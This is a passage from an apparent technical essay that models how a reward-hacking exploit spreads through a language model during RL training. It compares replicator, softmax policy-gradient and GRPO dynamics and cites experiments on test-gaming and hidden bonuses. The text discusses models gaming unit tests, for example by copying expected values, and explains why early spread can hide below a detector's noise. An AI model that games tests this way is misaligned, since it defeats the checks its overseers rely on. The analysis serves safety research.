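The same logarithm appears in population genetics when a single mutant arises among N individuals. Its starting share is 1/N, so the wait is about ln N / s, while the rise time does not depend on N. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (2026) treats the mutant's early growth and the original type's late decline as phases that last longer than the S-shaped middle by a factor of log N. When time is divided by log N and the number of individuals of the rarer type is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the graph resembles a tent with straight sides, and the S-shaped middle shrinks to its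 peak.

A lower starting share is therefore weak protection. A model that starts with 0.1% exploits still reaches the midpoint before one that starts with 1% if its selection rate is more than 1.5 times as high. This fits a result in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which reports 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with two small Qwen3 models. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the tests, which is nearly the midpoint. A model with a higher exploit rate before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset. For the same starting model, onset moved with the learning rate, the number of outputs per prompt and the order of the prompts. Runs with identical settings also differed, and no formula for the average path can capture that variation.

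Prime Intellect's experiments allow a rougher check on the logarithm in the midpoint formula. In each run the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned the hidden bonus for using one particular word. All the runs used the same settings, so the selection rate s should be about the same in each. The last column of the table shows the value of s calculated from the midpoint formula for each run.

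| Bonus word | Share before training | Steps to a share of 50% | Implied selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

The two more common words agree well. A selection rate of 0.23 also means that each doubling of the starting share saves about three steps (ln 2 / 0.23), at the low end of the three to five that Prime Intellect reports for words above 1%. The rarer words took much longer than the logarithmic dependence on starting share predicts. Their starting shares are uncertain, because all the published shares are multiples of 1 in 640 and the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. But even if the true share of "Tuesday" was as low as 1 in 25,000, near the lowest value consistent with one occurrence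 in 640, the implied selection rate would rise only to 0.10. Rare words seem to have started lower and also grown more slowly in log-odds. The logistic curve doesn't explain the slower growth, whereas the policy gradient's extra factor of x would produce something like it.

### Why a steady climb looks like a sudden jump

Every ten steps add exactly 1 to the exploit's log-odds in the coding model. The first ten steps raise the exploit's share from 1% to 2.7%, while the ten steps around the midpoint raise it from 38% to 62%. Halfway to the midpoint, the share is still only 9%. On a chart with a linear axis from 0 to 100%, the rise over the first ten steps is barely visible. If the chart covers a run of 1,000 steps, the rise from 10% to 90% takes up less than a twentieth of its width and looks almost vertical.

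A logarithmic axis for the share straightens the early part of the curve, where the share grows by about 10% per step and doubles every seven steps, but flattens the end, where the honest behavior is dying out. On a log-odds axis, the whole curve is a straight line.

The curve bends at its two ends because of the softmax. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm analyze a learner that accumulates the same payoffs but converts its scores to probabilities by picking the valid set of probabilities closest to the scores. With two behaviors, the share itself then rises in a straight line, and the losing behavior disappears in finite time. Under this rule, the coding model's exploit would go from 1% to 100% in 20 steps.

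Measurement error also hides the early growth. If a detector catches every exploit but wrongly flags 2% of honest outputs, the measured share is 0.02 + 0.98x, where x is the true share. When the exploit starts at 0.1%, its true share grows tenfold in the first 23 steps, but the measured share rises only from 2.1% to 3.0%, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise.

The true share passes 2% at step 30 and one half at step 69. If it starts at one in a million, it passes 2% at step 99 and one half at step 138. The gap is 39 steps in both cases because the time from 2% to one half depends only on the selection rate. A rarer exploit therefore takes longer to become visible, but this doesn't give more time to respond once it is.

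Even a perfect detector needs enough outputs to measure a low exploit share. When the true share is 0.1%, a batch of 256 outputs contains no exploit 77% of the time, and the log-odds of an observed share of zero can't be plotted. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* examines whether importance sampling can measure such low rates. This technique draws outputs from a model that cheats more often, then weights each output by how likely the model under study would have been to produce it. EleutherAI is trying this because a rate many orders of magnitude too small to produce a single exploit in the whole run would be good evidence that the run is safe. The method is difficult because many different texts count as exploits, and the substitute model may produce only some of them.

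An easier way to recover the early growth is to extend the log-odds line backward. If the visible part of a curve has a rise time of 44 steps, then s is 0.1, and if its midpoint is at step 69, the log-odds at step 0 would be −6.9, a share of 0.1%. This works only if the selection rate was the same during the hidden part. Valaška and Boďová fitted their lines only to shares between 5% and 95%, and in the coding model that window would leave out the first 16 steps. They also found, in simulated epidemics whose growth rates changed over time, that recording two variants with different delays could badly distort the slope while the log-odds still looked almost straight. A good logistic fit is therefore weak evidence that the selection rate was constant, and no evidence about the steps outside the fitted window.

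### Deriving the midpoint when the gap changes

In real training the honest behavior usually improves, so the gap changes from step to step. The log-odds still equal their starting value plus the learning rate times the accumulated gap A(t), the sum of all gaps up to step t. Setting them to zero gives the midpoint as the step where

learning rate · A(t) = ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)

If the learning rate follows a schedule, each step's gap has to be multiplied by that step's learning rate before summing. *Fitness in time-dependent environments includes a geometric contribution* (2011) sums contributions over time in the same way for a mutant in a periodically changing environment, and defines the mutant's selection coefficient by the total change in log-odds over a long time.

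The coding model needs an accumulated gap of 4.6 / 0.5 = 9.2, which takes 46 steps at a constant gap of 0.2. A learning rate ten times smaller, 0.05, gives the honest behavior time to improve. The exploit still earns 1.0 and starts at 1%, but it now needs an accumulated gap of 92.

Suppose the honest reward climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over the first 100 steps and then stays there, so the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. The gap averages 0.5 during the climb and adds up to 50 by step 100, out of the 92 needed to reach the midpoint. The exploit's share is then 11%. At 0.2 per step, the remaining 42 takes about 210 more steps, which puts the midpoint near step 310. With a constant gap, the midpoint would have come at step 115 for a gap of 0.8 and at step 460 for a gap of 0.2.

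In this run, the log-odds rise steeply and then more slowly. Extending the later straight part back to step 0 gives a starting share of 4.3%, more than four times the true share. A reward gap estimated from the second half of the curve would be right for that half, but it would not show that the exploit made most of its early gains while the honest behavior was weak.

If the honest reward climbs from 0.2 to 1.0 over the same 100 steps, the gap shrinks to zero and the accumulated gap stops at 40. The log-odds rise by 0.05 × 40 = 2, from −4.6 to −2.6, and the exploit's share stops growing at 7%. The exploit's final share depends on how fast the honest reward rises. If the climb takes 230 steps, the exploit ends at one half. If it takes 300 steps, the exploit passes one half at step 155 and settles at 80%.

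An exact tie is a special case. If the honest reward stops at 0.99, a gap of 0.01 remains, and the exploit's share reaches one half after about 5,000 more steps. If the exploit sometimes fails and earns 0.95 on average, while the honest reward reaches 1.0, the gap turns negative and the exploit's share falls. Both cases assume that the honest reward improves regardless of the exploit's share, but a model that has mostly stopped solving tasks honestly gets less practice at it.

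When the future gap is unknown, a lower limit on it still gives the latest possible midpoint. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that if one action always beats another by at least δ, the difference between their scores grows at a rate of at least the learning rate times δ. In the coding model with a learning rate of 0.05, if the gap never falls below 0.2, the midpoint comes by step 460.

The order of the gaps affects when the log-odds cross zero. If easy problems come first, the honest behavior does well early and the gaps are small, so the accumulated gap should reach its threshold later than with shuffled problems. But Deng and colleagues found that an easy-first order led to earlier onset than many of the other orders they tried. They suggest this may be because the hard problems then come late, when correct answers are too rare to compete with an exploit the model has already discovered.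 For this to outweigh the slow start, something besides a single accumulated gap must affect onset, such as differences between prompts or the effect that training on one prompt has on the others.

In Prime Intellect's experiments, the bonus word took over in 47 steps when the model already scored full marks on the visible task, and in 77 steps when that task had seven conditions and the model was still improving on them. This seems to contradict the case in which growth stops, but the two reward schemes differ. In the coding model, a perfect honest solution earns exactly what the exploit earns. Prime Intellect added the bonus on top of the visible score, so a model with full marks could still earn more by using the word. Part of the difference in speed may come from the size of this advantage, because fitting in an unrelated word can lower the score on a demanding visible task but not on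 a trivial one. Prime Intellect instead attributes the difference to competition between the two rewards for the limited signal in each update.

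## Why the ordinary softmax policy gradient gives a different sigmoid

Under the replicator equation, the coding model's exploit rises from 1% of outputs to one half in about 46 steps. Under the ordinary softmax policy gradient, with the same learning rate and reward gap, the same rise takes about 541 steps. The curve is still S-shaped, but the flat start lasts far longer, the middle is less steep, and the honest behavior takes longer to disappear at the end.

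### The update for two logits

The expected update changes each logit by η · xᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄), where η is the learning rate. With two behaviors, the exploit's advantage is (1 − x)Δ and the honest behavior's is −xΔ, so at each step

the exploit's logit changes by η · x · (1 − x)Δ

the honest logit changes by −η · (1 − x) · xΔ

The two changes have the same size and opposite signs. The log-odds L are the difference between the logits, which gives

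dL/dt = 2ηΔ · x(1 − x)

A small change in the log-odds moves the share by x(1 − x) times as much, so

dx/dt = 2ηΔ · x²(1 − x)²

Hennes and colleagues write the equation for any number of behaviors, and with two it reduces to this one.

The factor x(1 − x) in the replicator equation appears squared in the ordinary softmax policy gradient because the slope of the softmax enters twice. The algorithm moves each logit in proportion to how much the expected reward would rise if that logit increased. A rare behavior's share barely responds to its logit, so this gradient is close to zero and the logit hardly moves. The share then responds only weakly to that small move.

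Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several learning rules for two actions and found that they all contain the reward gap, multiplied by different factors. Gradient ascent on the probability itself has no extra factor, so the share rises in a straight line. Cross learning has one factor of x(1 − x), and the softmax policy gradient, which they did not include, has two.

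### Why a rare behavior waits

The factor also follows from counting samples. While the exploit is rare, each sampled exploit raises the exploit's log-odds by about 2ηΔ on average, or 0.2 in the coding model, regardless of its exact share. At a share of 1%, only one output in a hundred is an exploit, so the log-odds rise by about 0.002 per output on average.

If the model produces one output per step, it samples about 28 exploits on average before the exploit's share reaches one half. If the share starts at 0.1%, it samples about 40. The number of exploits needed grows only logarithmically as the starting share shrinks, so the wait is ten times longer almost entirely because the model samples exploits less often.

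The expression 2x(1 − x) is the probability that two outputs drawn at random show different behaviors, which allows the behaviors to be compared. Under the softmax policy gradient, the log-odds rise at the selection rate multiplied by this probability. The probability is about 2% when the exploit's share is 1%, and it peaks at one half when the share is 50%. The softmax policy gradient therefore moves at most half as fast as the replicator equation.

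### One logit or two

Published formulas for this curve differ by a factor of two. Rad and colleagues describe two behaviors with a single logit z, where the share is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The expected update is then η · x(1 − x)Δ, and since L equals z, the log-odds rise at

dL/dt = ηΔ · x(1 − x)

With two logits, the gradient pushes one up and the other down by the same amount, so the difference between them grows twice as fast as a single logit would. With a single logit, the coding model's exploit would reach its midpoint after about 1,082 steps instead of 541. Comparing step counts from different papers therefore requires knowing which version each one uses. The numbers below assume two logits.

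### Solving the equation

Written in log-odds, x(1 − x) equals 1/(2 + 2 cosh L), where cosh L is the average of exp(L) and exp(−L). The equation becomes

(1 + cosh L) · dL = ηΔ · dt

Integrating both sides gives

L + sinh L = L₀ + sinh L₀ + ηΔ · t

Here sinh L is (exp(L) − exp(−L))/2, which is half the difference between the odds and the inverse odds. Under the replicator equation, the left side is L alone. The sinh L term is close to zero when the share is near one half, and much larger in magnitude than L when either behavior is rare. At a share of 1%, L is −4.6 and sinh L is −49.5.

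The midpoint comes when L reaches zero:

midpoint = [ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) + ½ · ((1 − x₀)/x₀ − x₀/(1 − x₀))] / (ηΔ)

For a rare behavior, the second term is about 1/(2x₀), so the wait grows in inverse proportion to the starting share x₀. Under the replicator equation, it grows with the logarithm of 1/x₀.

The next table compares the two curves using values calculated from the formulas, not measured. Times are in units of 1/(ηΔ), which is 10 steps for the coding model.

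| Quantity | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, starting from 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Midpoint, starting from 1% | 4.6 | 54.1 |
| Midpoint, starting from 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| Midpoint, starting from one in a million | 13.8 | about 500,000 |
| Rise time (10% to 90%) | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Steepest slope, share per unit of time | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| From one half to 99% | 4.6 | 54.1 |

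The coding model's rise time is about 133 steps, compared with 44 under the replicator equation. The exploit's share takes 541 steps to grow from 1% to 50%, and nearly half of them, 257, pass before it reaches 2%. The next doubling, to 4%, takes 132 steps, and the one after that takes 70. After 46 steps, when the replicator curve reaches 50%, the exploit's share is still 1.1%.

The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so it ends as slowly as it begins. At a time t after the midpoint, the honest behavior's share is roughly 1/(2ηΔt). It falls to 1% after 541 steps and to 0.1% after about 5,060, compared with 46 and 69 steps under the replicator equation. A behavior that seems to have settled at 98% or 99% may therefore still be rising, so an apparent plateau is not evidence of a stable mixture.

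### Logistic fits to a softmax curve

Fitting a logistic curve to part of this kind of run gives wrong estimates for the rest of it. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 133 steps, which implies a selection rate of 0.033 per step. With the midpoint at step 541, extrapolating back at that rate gives a starting share of about two in a hundred million, when the true value is 1%. Extrapolating forward from the start overestimates the wait. The log-odds rise by 0.00198 at the first step, and at that constant rate they would take about 2,300 steps to reach zero, the midpoint, which is more than four times the actual wait.

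On a log-odds chart, the replicator curve is a straight line, while the softmax curve is 25 times steeper at 50% than at 1%. Plotting L + sinh L instead of L turns the whole softmax curve into a straight line with slope ηΔ. While the exploit is rare, plotting the inverse share 1/x also gives a nearly straight line, which falls by about 2ηΔ per step. In the coding model, 1/x starts at 100 and falls by about 0.2 per step.

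In Prime Intellect's hidden-bonus runs, the rarest word took at least nine times as many steps to reach one half as the most common one. The logistic formula predicts a ratio of 2.6 and the softmax formula predicts 38, so the runs fall between the two. Normalized rewards and the Adam optimizer, two common additions to the plain rule, can weaken the factor x without removing it.

### When the rewards change

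If the gap varies over time, the formula keeps its form, with η times the accumulated gap in place of ηΔ · t, and the order of the gaps still doesn't affect the final share. But with a learning rate of 0.05, the exploit needs an accumulated gap of 1,082 to go from 1% to one half, compared with 92 under the replicator equation. In the earlier example where the honest reward catches up with the exploit's after 100 steps, the exploit's share stops at 1.04% instead of 7%. So under this rule, a model that quickly learns to do the task honestly has a much better chance of doing so before a rare exploit spreads.

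The same inertia slows the removal of an exploit that has already taken over. Suppose engineers repair the unit tests so that the exploit earns nothing and the honest behavior earns 0.8 more than the exploit. If the exploit's share had reached 99%, honest programs take about 135 steps to return to half of the outputs. If it had reached 99.9%, they take about 1,270 steps. The replicator equation gives 11 and 17 steps for these two cases.

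Hennes and colleagues showed how this inertia hurts a learner in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the other. The learner's opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best fixed choice. Under the softmax policy gradient, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even though they tuned the step size for each game length. When they added a third move that always loses, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The regret of multiplicative weights stayed constant. The learners saw every payoff exactly, so sampling noise played no part.

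### Convergence rates and bad starting points

Theorists have also studied whether the same update always finds the best action, and how fast. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) credits Agarwal and colleagues with proving that it eventually does, but their proof gave no convergence rate.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bounds the shortfall, which is the best action's reward minus the policy's average reward. With K actions that start equally likely, rewards between 0 and 1, and a learning rate of 0.4, the shortfall after t steps is at most 5K²/t. The paper also proves that the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t) for any learning rate up to 1, so it can't shrink exponentially. The two-behavior solution has the same 1/t decay. Late in training,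 the losing behavior's share is about 1/(2ηΔt), which makes the shortfall about 1/(2ηt).

For an arbitrary start, their upper bound is 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. With two behaviors, the better one never loses share, so c is its starting share. For the coding model at a learning rate of 0.4, the bound guarantees that the exploit has passed one half by step 100,000, while the exact midpoint is step 676. The 1/t convergence rate therefore describes the tail of the curve and is a poor guide to how long the exploit takes to reach one half.

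With three actions, the best one can at first lose ground to a worse one. Mei and colleagues used rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, in that order, the policy was close to the optimum within 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best action started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, it took more than 7,000 steps. The second-best action's advantage is almost as large as the best one's and it starts five times as common, so its logit initially rises more than four times as fast. It takes over, and by then the best action has only a tiny share and a reward only 0.1 higher, so displacing the second-best takes a long time. Under the replicator equation with the same learning rate, the best action would overtake the second-best after about 40 steps.

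Later that year, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) measured these delays in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. They gave one action a slightly higher reward than all the others and recorded the escape time, after which the policy's shortfall stayed below 90% of the reward gap. As the best action's starting probability fell, the escape time came closer to being inversely proportional to it, as in the 1/(2x₀) formula. They also proved a lower bound of the same form for learning rates up to 1, and found that larger learning rates and normalized gradients didn't reliably help.

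Their remedy, the escort transform, makes each probability proportional to the absolute value of its score raised to a power p, which changes the factor x in the gradient to x^(1−1/p). This factor is the square root of x at p = 2 and disappears at p = 1. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) keeps the softmax and deliberately biases the gradient estimate, because the true gradient is very small where one action dominates.

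Entropy regularization, which adds a bonus of strength τ for randomness, changes how the curve starts and ends. Mei and colleagues prove in their first paper that, with this bonus, the shortfall from a slightly different optimum shrinks exponentially. For two behaviors, the gap Δ becomes Δ − τL. If τ is 0.05, an exploit at 1% has an effective gap of 0.43 instead of 0.2, so it starts to spread about twice as fast. It settles at 98% instead of 100%.

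In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) attribute the long delay in the three-action example to "self-trapping". Actions worse than the dominant one pull the average reward down, so the dominant action has a positive advantage and is reinforced. Their rule multiplies each term of the gradient by a weight that depends on the advantage times the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the action's probability). In the limiting version, this removes the terms for all actions with a negative advantage. They prove that the escape time under their rule depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the dominant action's probability and the best one's, and in their example the rule escapes much faster than the ordinary gradient.

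That logarithm doesn't help a rare behavior with only one rival, because the bound also contains a factor of 1/ε, where ε is the total share of everything except the dominant action. With two behaviors, ε is the rare behavior's starting share. There are also no worse actions to remove, and the limiting version of the rule gives dL/dt = 2ηΔ · x(1 − x)², which is marginally slower than the ordinary policy gradient. The rule fixes self-trapping, but a rare behavior still spreads slowly at first because it is rarely sampled.

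### The curve for a neural network

In a language model, the log-odds L of an exploit depend on the parameters in some complicated way. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) writes out the gradient of a softmax policy whose scores come from a network. With two behaviors, that expression reduces to

gradient of x = x(1 − x) · gradient of L

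If each behavior's mean reward stays fixed, the expected reward is r₂ + xΔ, and its gradient is Δ · x(1 − x) times the gradient of L. The policy gradient moves the parameters by η times that vector. The resulting change in L is the product of the parameter change with the gradient of L, so

dL/dt = ηΔ · x(1 − x) · |gradient of L|²

The last factor is the squared length of the gradient of L, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the odds of the exploit. With one logit per behavior, the gradient is +1 for the exploit's logit and −1 for the honest one, so its squared length is 2. With a single logit, the squared length is 1. Both earlier formulas are therefore special cases of this one.

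The natural gradient, applied to the two behavior shares, also makes the log-odds rise at the constant speed ηΔ. It divides the step by x(1 − x) · |gradient of L|², so both factors cancel.

If the squared length stays constant during training, a network follows the softmax curve at a speed scaled by a constant factor. If it changes, the shape of the curve changes too. The curve would be logistic if the squared length were proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)), which would make the network much more responsive to exploits while they were rare. The theory neither guarantees this nor rules it out. A real run could also differ from the formula because mean rewards shift during training, while the derivation holds them fixed.

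### Exploits that take several unlikely tokens

A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are fragments of words, one at a time. An exploit may need several unlikely choices in a row, such as opening the test file, copying the expected values and then printing them. The exploit's share is the product of the probabilities of those choices.

Suppose each choice has its own pair of logits, and an output that starts the exploit but abandons it earns the same reward as an honest one. Then each choice's log-odds rise at 2ηΔ · x · (1 − p), where x is the share of outputs that complete the exploit and p is the probability of that choice. No choice earns credit unless all of them occur, so every choice's log-odds rise slowly while x is small. The following table again shows calculated values, using the coding model's rewards and choices that each start at 10% probability.

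| Unlikely choices in a row | Starting share | Steps to midpoint | Steps if one choice had the same starting share | Steps under the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 66 | 66 | 22 |
| 2 | 1% | 389 | 541 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 2,400 | about 5,100 | 69 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 17,000 | about 50,000 | 92 |

Each further choice in a chain multiplies the wait by six or seven. But at a given starting share, a chain of moderately unlikely choices spreads faster than one very unlikely choice, because each sampled exploit strengthens several sets of logits at once. This appears in the network formula as a larger squared gradient length. Two exploits that both start at a 1% share can therefore have quite different waits. The natural gradient, applied to the token choices themselves, removes this difference, so every chain takes the replicator time.

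The result depends heavily on the assumption about abandoned exploits. Suppose a half-finished exploit fails the tests and earns 0. If the exploit requires two choices, each with probability 10%, an output that makes the first choice earns 0.1 on average, far below the honest 0.8, so training makes the first choice less likely. Training makes the second choice more likely only through outputs that make the first, and these become rarer. By the time the second choice's probability exceeds 80%, the point at which the first becomes worthwhile, the first choice's probability has fallen to roughly 0.003%. Under exact expected updates, the exploit still takes over, but after several hundred thousand steps instead of 389. In a real run, it would probably never appear.

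*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives a worst case built from a chain of dependent decisions, with at most three actions at each point. All actions start equally likely and the algorithm knows the exact gradient. Even so, the number of steps needed to learn each main link is at least roughly the number needed for the link two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one link took 1,000 steps, the link two places later would take at least about 30,000, and the one two places after that over five million. The natural policy gradient needs a number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of situations in the problem.

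Li and colleagues chose the problem to be hard, and their lower bound applies only to that problem, so it doesn't show that ordinary exploits behave this way. Language models also share parameters across contexts, so training on one prompt can make a token more likely on another, and graders that give partial credit can reward the first steps of a chain. Still, this learning rule can fail to learn a long exploit even when that exploit would earn the most reward.

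### Where the replicator comparison holds

*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) observes that the policy gradient's update to the logits is the same as the replicator equation's update to the probabilities. Both updates are indeed xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), but adding a number to a rare behavior's logit changes its share far less than adding the same number to the share itself. This is why the two rules already differ greatly at the first training step of the coding example.

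With two behaviors, the same one wins under both rules, its share never falls, and a behavior with zero probability never appears. Rad and colleagues call their equation a "replicator-skeleton", which is a fair name given these similarities.

With three or more behaviors, the best behavior's share can fall at first under the softmax policy gradient, as in Mei and colleagues' example, while under the replicator equation it always rises. The two also differ when two behaviors earn the same reward and a third earns less. The replicator equation keeps the ratio between the tied behaviors constant. Under the softmax policy gradient, the more common of the two gets the larger update at every step, so its lead keeps growing, as both Barzdukas and colleagues and the research group Geodesic have proved.

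Geodesic applied the model to a case with almost the same numbers as the coding example. An AI can fail a task, complete it faithfully with 80% success, or use a hack that always works. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy first learned to do the task faithfully, then moved to the hack with more training. In simulations with small groups of sampled outputs, some runs sampled the hack early by chance and learned it, even from a starting point that had looked safe under exact gradients. With exact gradients, the switch to the hack happens at a definite time, which is far later under the softmax law than under the replicator equation. With few samples per step, the timing varies from run to run.

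## How language-model training recipes change the curve

Methods for training language models start from the softmax policy gradient and then rescale or limit its updates. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. For the coding model, with the same learning rate and very large groups, GRPO takes about 212 steps to bring the exploit from 1% to 50%, compared with 46 for the replicator equation and 541 for the ordinary policy gradient. Group size, clipping, penalties and the choice of optimizer also change the number of steps.

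### One GRPO update

For a group of G outputs with mean reward r̄ and standard deviation σ, GRPO gives output i the normalized advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

It then takes the usual policy-gradient step, averaged over the group. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so with one logit per behavior the exploit's log-odds change by

(2η / G) · (sum of the exploits' advantages)

Suppose a group of eight contains one exploit and seven honest programs, two of which fail. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each output that passes an advantage of +0.58 and each that fails −1.73. The exploit gets the same advantage as an honest program that passes, and its share grows only because it never fails. At a learning rate of 0.5, its log-odds rise by 0.072, which takes it from 1% to 1.07% of outputs. Without dividing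 by the standard deviation, they would rise by 0.031.

If all seven honest programs pass, which happens 21% of the time, every output earns the same reward and the group changes nothing.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for pass-or-fail rewards, this update equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favors passing outputs and the average direction that favors failing ones. Without dividing by σ, the multiplier is σ². Because σ is at most one half, the division always enlarges the step, and by the largest factor in groups where nearly all outputs pass or nearly all fail.

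### The equation of Rad and colleagues

Rad and colleagues take the limit of very large groups, in which the group's mean and standard deviation equal those of the whole policy. They sort answers into good and bad and let the grader make mistakes. Youden's index, J, is the grader's true-positive rate, TPR, minus its false-positive rate, FPR, and it equals the gap between the mean rewards of good and bad answers. With a single logit, the share x of bad answers follows

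dx/dt = −η · (J/σ) · x²(1 − x)²

where σ² = m(1 − m) and m = TPR − J·x is the mean reward. The squared factors come from the softmax, as in the ordinary policy gradient, and the division by σ is new. The coding model's exploit fits the same equation, with the exploit in the place of the bad answers. Here TPR is 0.8, FPR is 1 and J is −0.2.

If the grader makes no mistakes, σ equals √(x(1 − x)), and the equation becomes

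dx/dt = −η · [x(1 − x)]^(3/2)

The exponent is 1 under the replicator equation and 2 under the ordinary policy gradient, so GRPO with perfect rewards falls halfway between them. Rad and colleagues solve this case exactly. Define

φ(x) = (2x − 1) / √(x(1 − x))

Along the solution, φ falls by η/2 at every step, and the share follows from it as

x = ½ + ½ · φ / √(4 + φ²)

Late in training, the bad share shrinks as 4/(η²t²), faster than the 1/t of the ordinary policy gradient. Once nearly every output passes, σ approaches zero, and dividing by σ amplifies the few remaining differences in reward. If the grader sometimes rejects good answers, rewards keep varying even when every answer is good, so σ settles at √(TPR(1 − TPR)) and the bad share shrinks as 1/t again.

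When an exploit always passes, the second half of its takeover is faster than the first. In the coding model with very large groups, the exploit takes 212 steps to go from 1% to 50% but only about 46 more to reach 99%. The curve is therefore not symmetric about its midpoint, and a logistic fit to its upper half would put the start of the takeover far too late.

Rad and colleagues also allow several kinds of good and bad answers, each with its own logit. The speed is then multiplied by the sum of squared shares within the good answers plus the same sum within the bad ones. This factor is 2 when there is one kind of each and 0.2 when there are ten equally common kinds of each, so a behavior with many kinds spreads more slowly. When J is negative, one kind of bad answer gradually crowds out the others, which raises the factor.

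### A speed ratio printed upside down

Rad and colleagues summarize the effect of grader mistakes as "rate, not fate": a positive J leads to the same end state, only later. They print the speed with a noisy grader, relative to the speed with a perfect one, as proportional to 1/J. That would make a worse grader train faster. Their own differential equation gives

speed ratio = J · √(x(1 − x)) / σ

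so the printed ratio is inverted. The sentence that follows it, which says that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, has the right direction.

The doubling holds only when good and bad answers are about equally common. Take a grader that errs a quarter of the time on both good and bad answers, so that J is 0.5. When half the answers are bad, training runs at half the speed it would with a perfect grader. When only 1% are bad, it runs at about 11% of that speed, because the grader's mistakes keep σ at 0.44, while a perfect grader's σ would be 0.10. No fixed multiple of the training time can make up for this noise, because the share of bad answers eventually falls as 1/t with the noisy grader and as 1/t² with a perfect one.

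The type of grading mistake also matters. Consider a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time and two graders with J = 0.3. The first rejects 70% of good answers and never passes a bad one, while the second passes 70% of bad answers and never rejects a good one. By the equation, training starts about 2.3 times faster with the first, because most rewards are zero and σ is small. Late in training the second is faster, since only the grader that never rejects good answers gives the 1/t² tail. Rad and colleagues' runs, which were short and started from low accuracy, did better with the first grader. They cite this as support for their tail formulas, but those formulas predict an advantage for the second.

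### The wait when only the exploit passes

Suppose a task is so hard that honest attempts never pass, while a rare exploit always does. The rewards are then exactly 0 and 1, the gap is 1, and σ is √(x(1 − x)), where x is now the exploit's share. With two logits the speed doubles, and

dx/dt = 2η · [x(1 − x)]^(3/2)

so φ rises by η per step. At one half φ is zero, which gives

midpoint = (1 − 2x₀) / (η · √(x₀(1 − x₀)))

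A rare exploit with starting share x₀ takes about 1/(η√x₀) to reach 50%. This time is 9.85/η from a 1% start and 31.6/η from 0.1%, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about 3.2 times as long. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 5.3/η, compared with 4.4/η under the replicator equation and 13.3/η under the ordinary policy gradient. At 50%, the share grows at the same rate as under the replicator equation.

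GRPO changes the curve because, in large groups, it performs ordinary policy-gradient ascent on 2·arcsin(√x) instead of the success rate x, an explanation *Bay and Yearick* credit to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. This function is steep near 0 and 1, so a small improvement on a prompt solved 5% of the time counts more than twice as much as the same improvement on a prompt solved half the time.

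### Finite groups

The square-root law requires groups large enough to estimate σ well when exploits are rare. Real groups often have 8 or 16 outputs. If one output passes in a group of G = 16, its advantage is √(G − 1) = √15, or about 3.9, which is the largest advantage a group of 16 can produce, whatever the exploit's true share. The large-group formula gives 9.9 for an exploit at 1% and 31.6 for one at 0.1%.

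The chance that a group contains an exploit is about G·x, and each such group moves the log-odds by 2η√(G − 1)/G. The expected speed is therefore

dL/dt ≈ 2η · √(G − 1) · x

This is the ordinary policy gradient with a learning rate √(G − 1) times larger. The wait for a very rare exploit is again proportional to 1/x₀, and the square-root law holds only while x is well above 1/G.

The table below gives the midpoint, in units of 1/η, when the exploit always passes and honest attempts never do. The column for groups of 16 comes from integrating Bay and Yearick's exact expected update, which sums over every possible number of passes in a group.

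| Starting share | Replicator equation | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 9.8 | 16 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 32 | 134 | 506 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1,000 | about 129,000 | about 500,000 |

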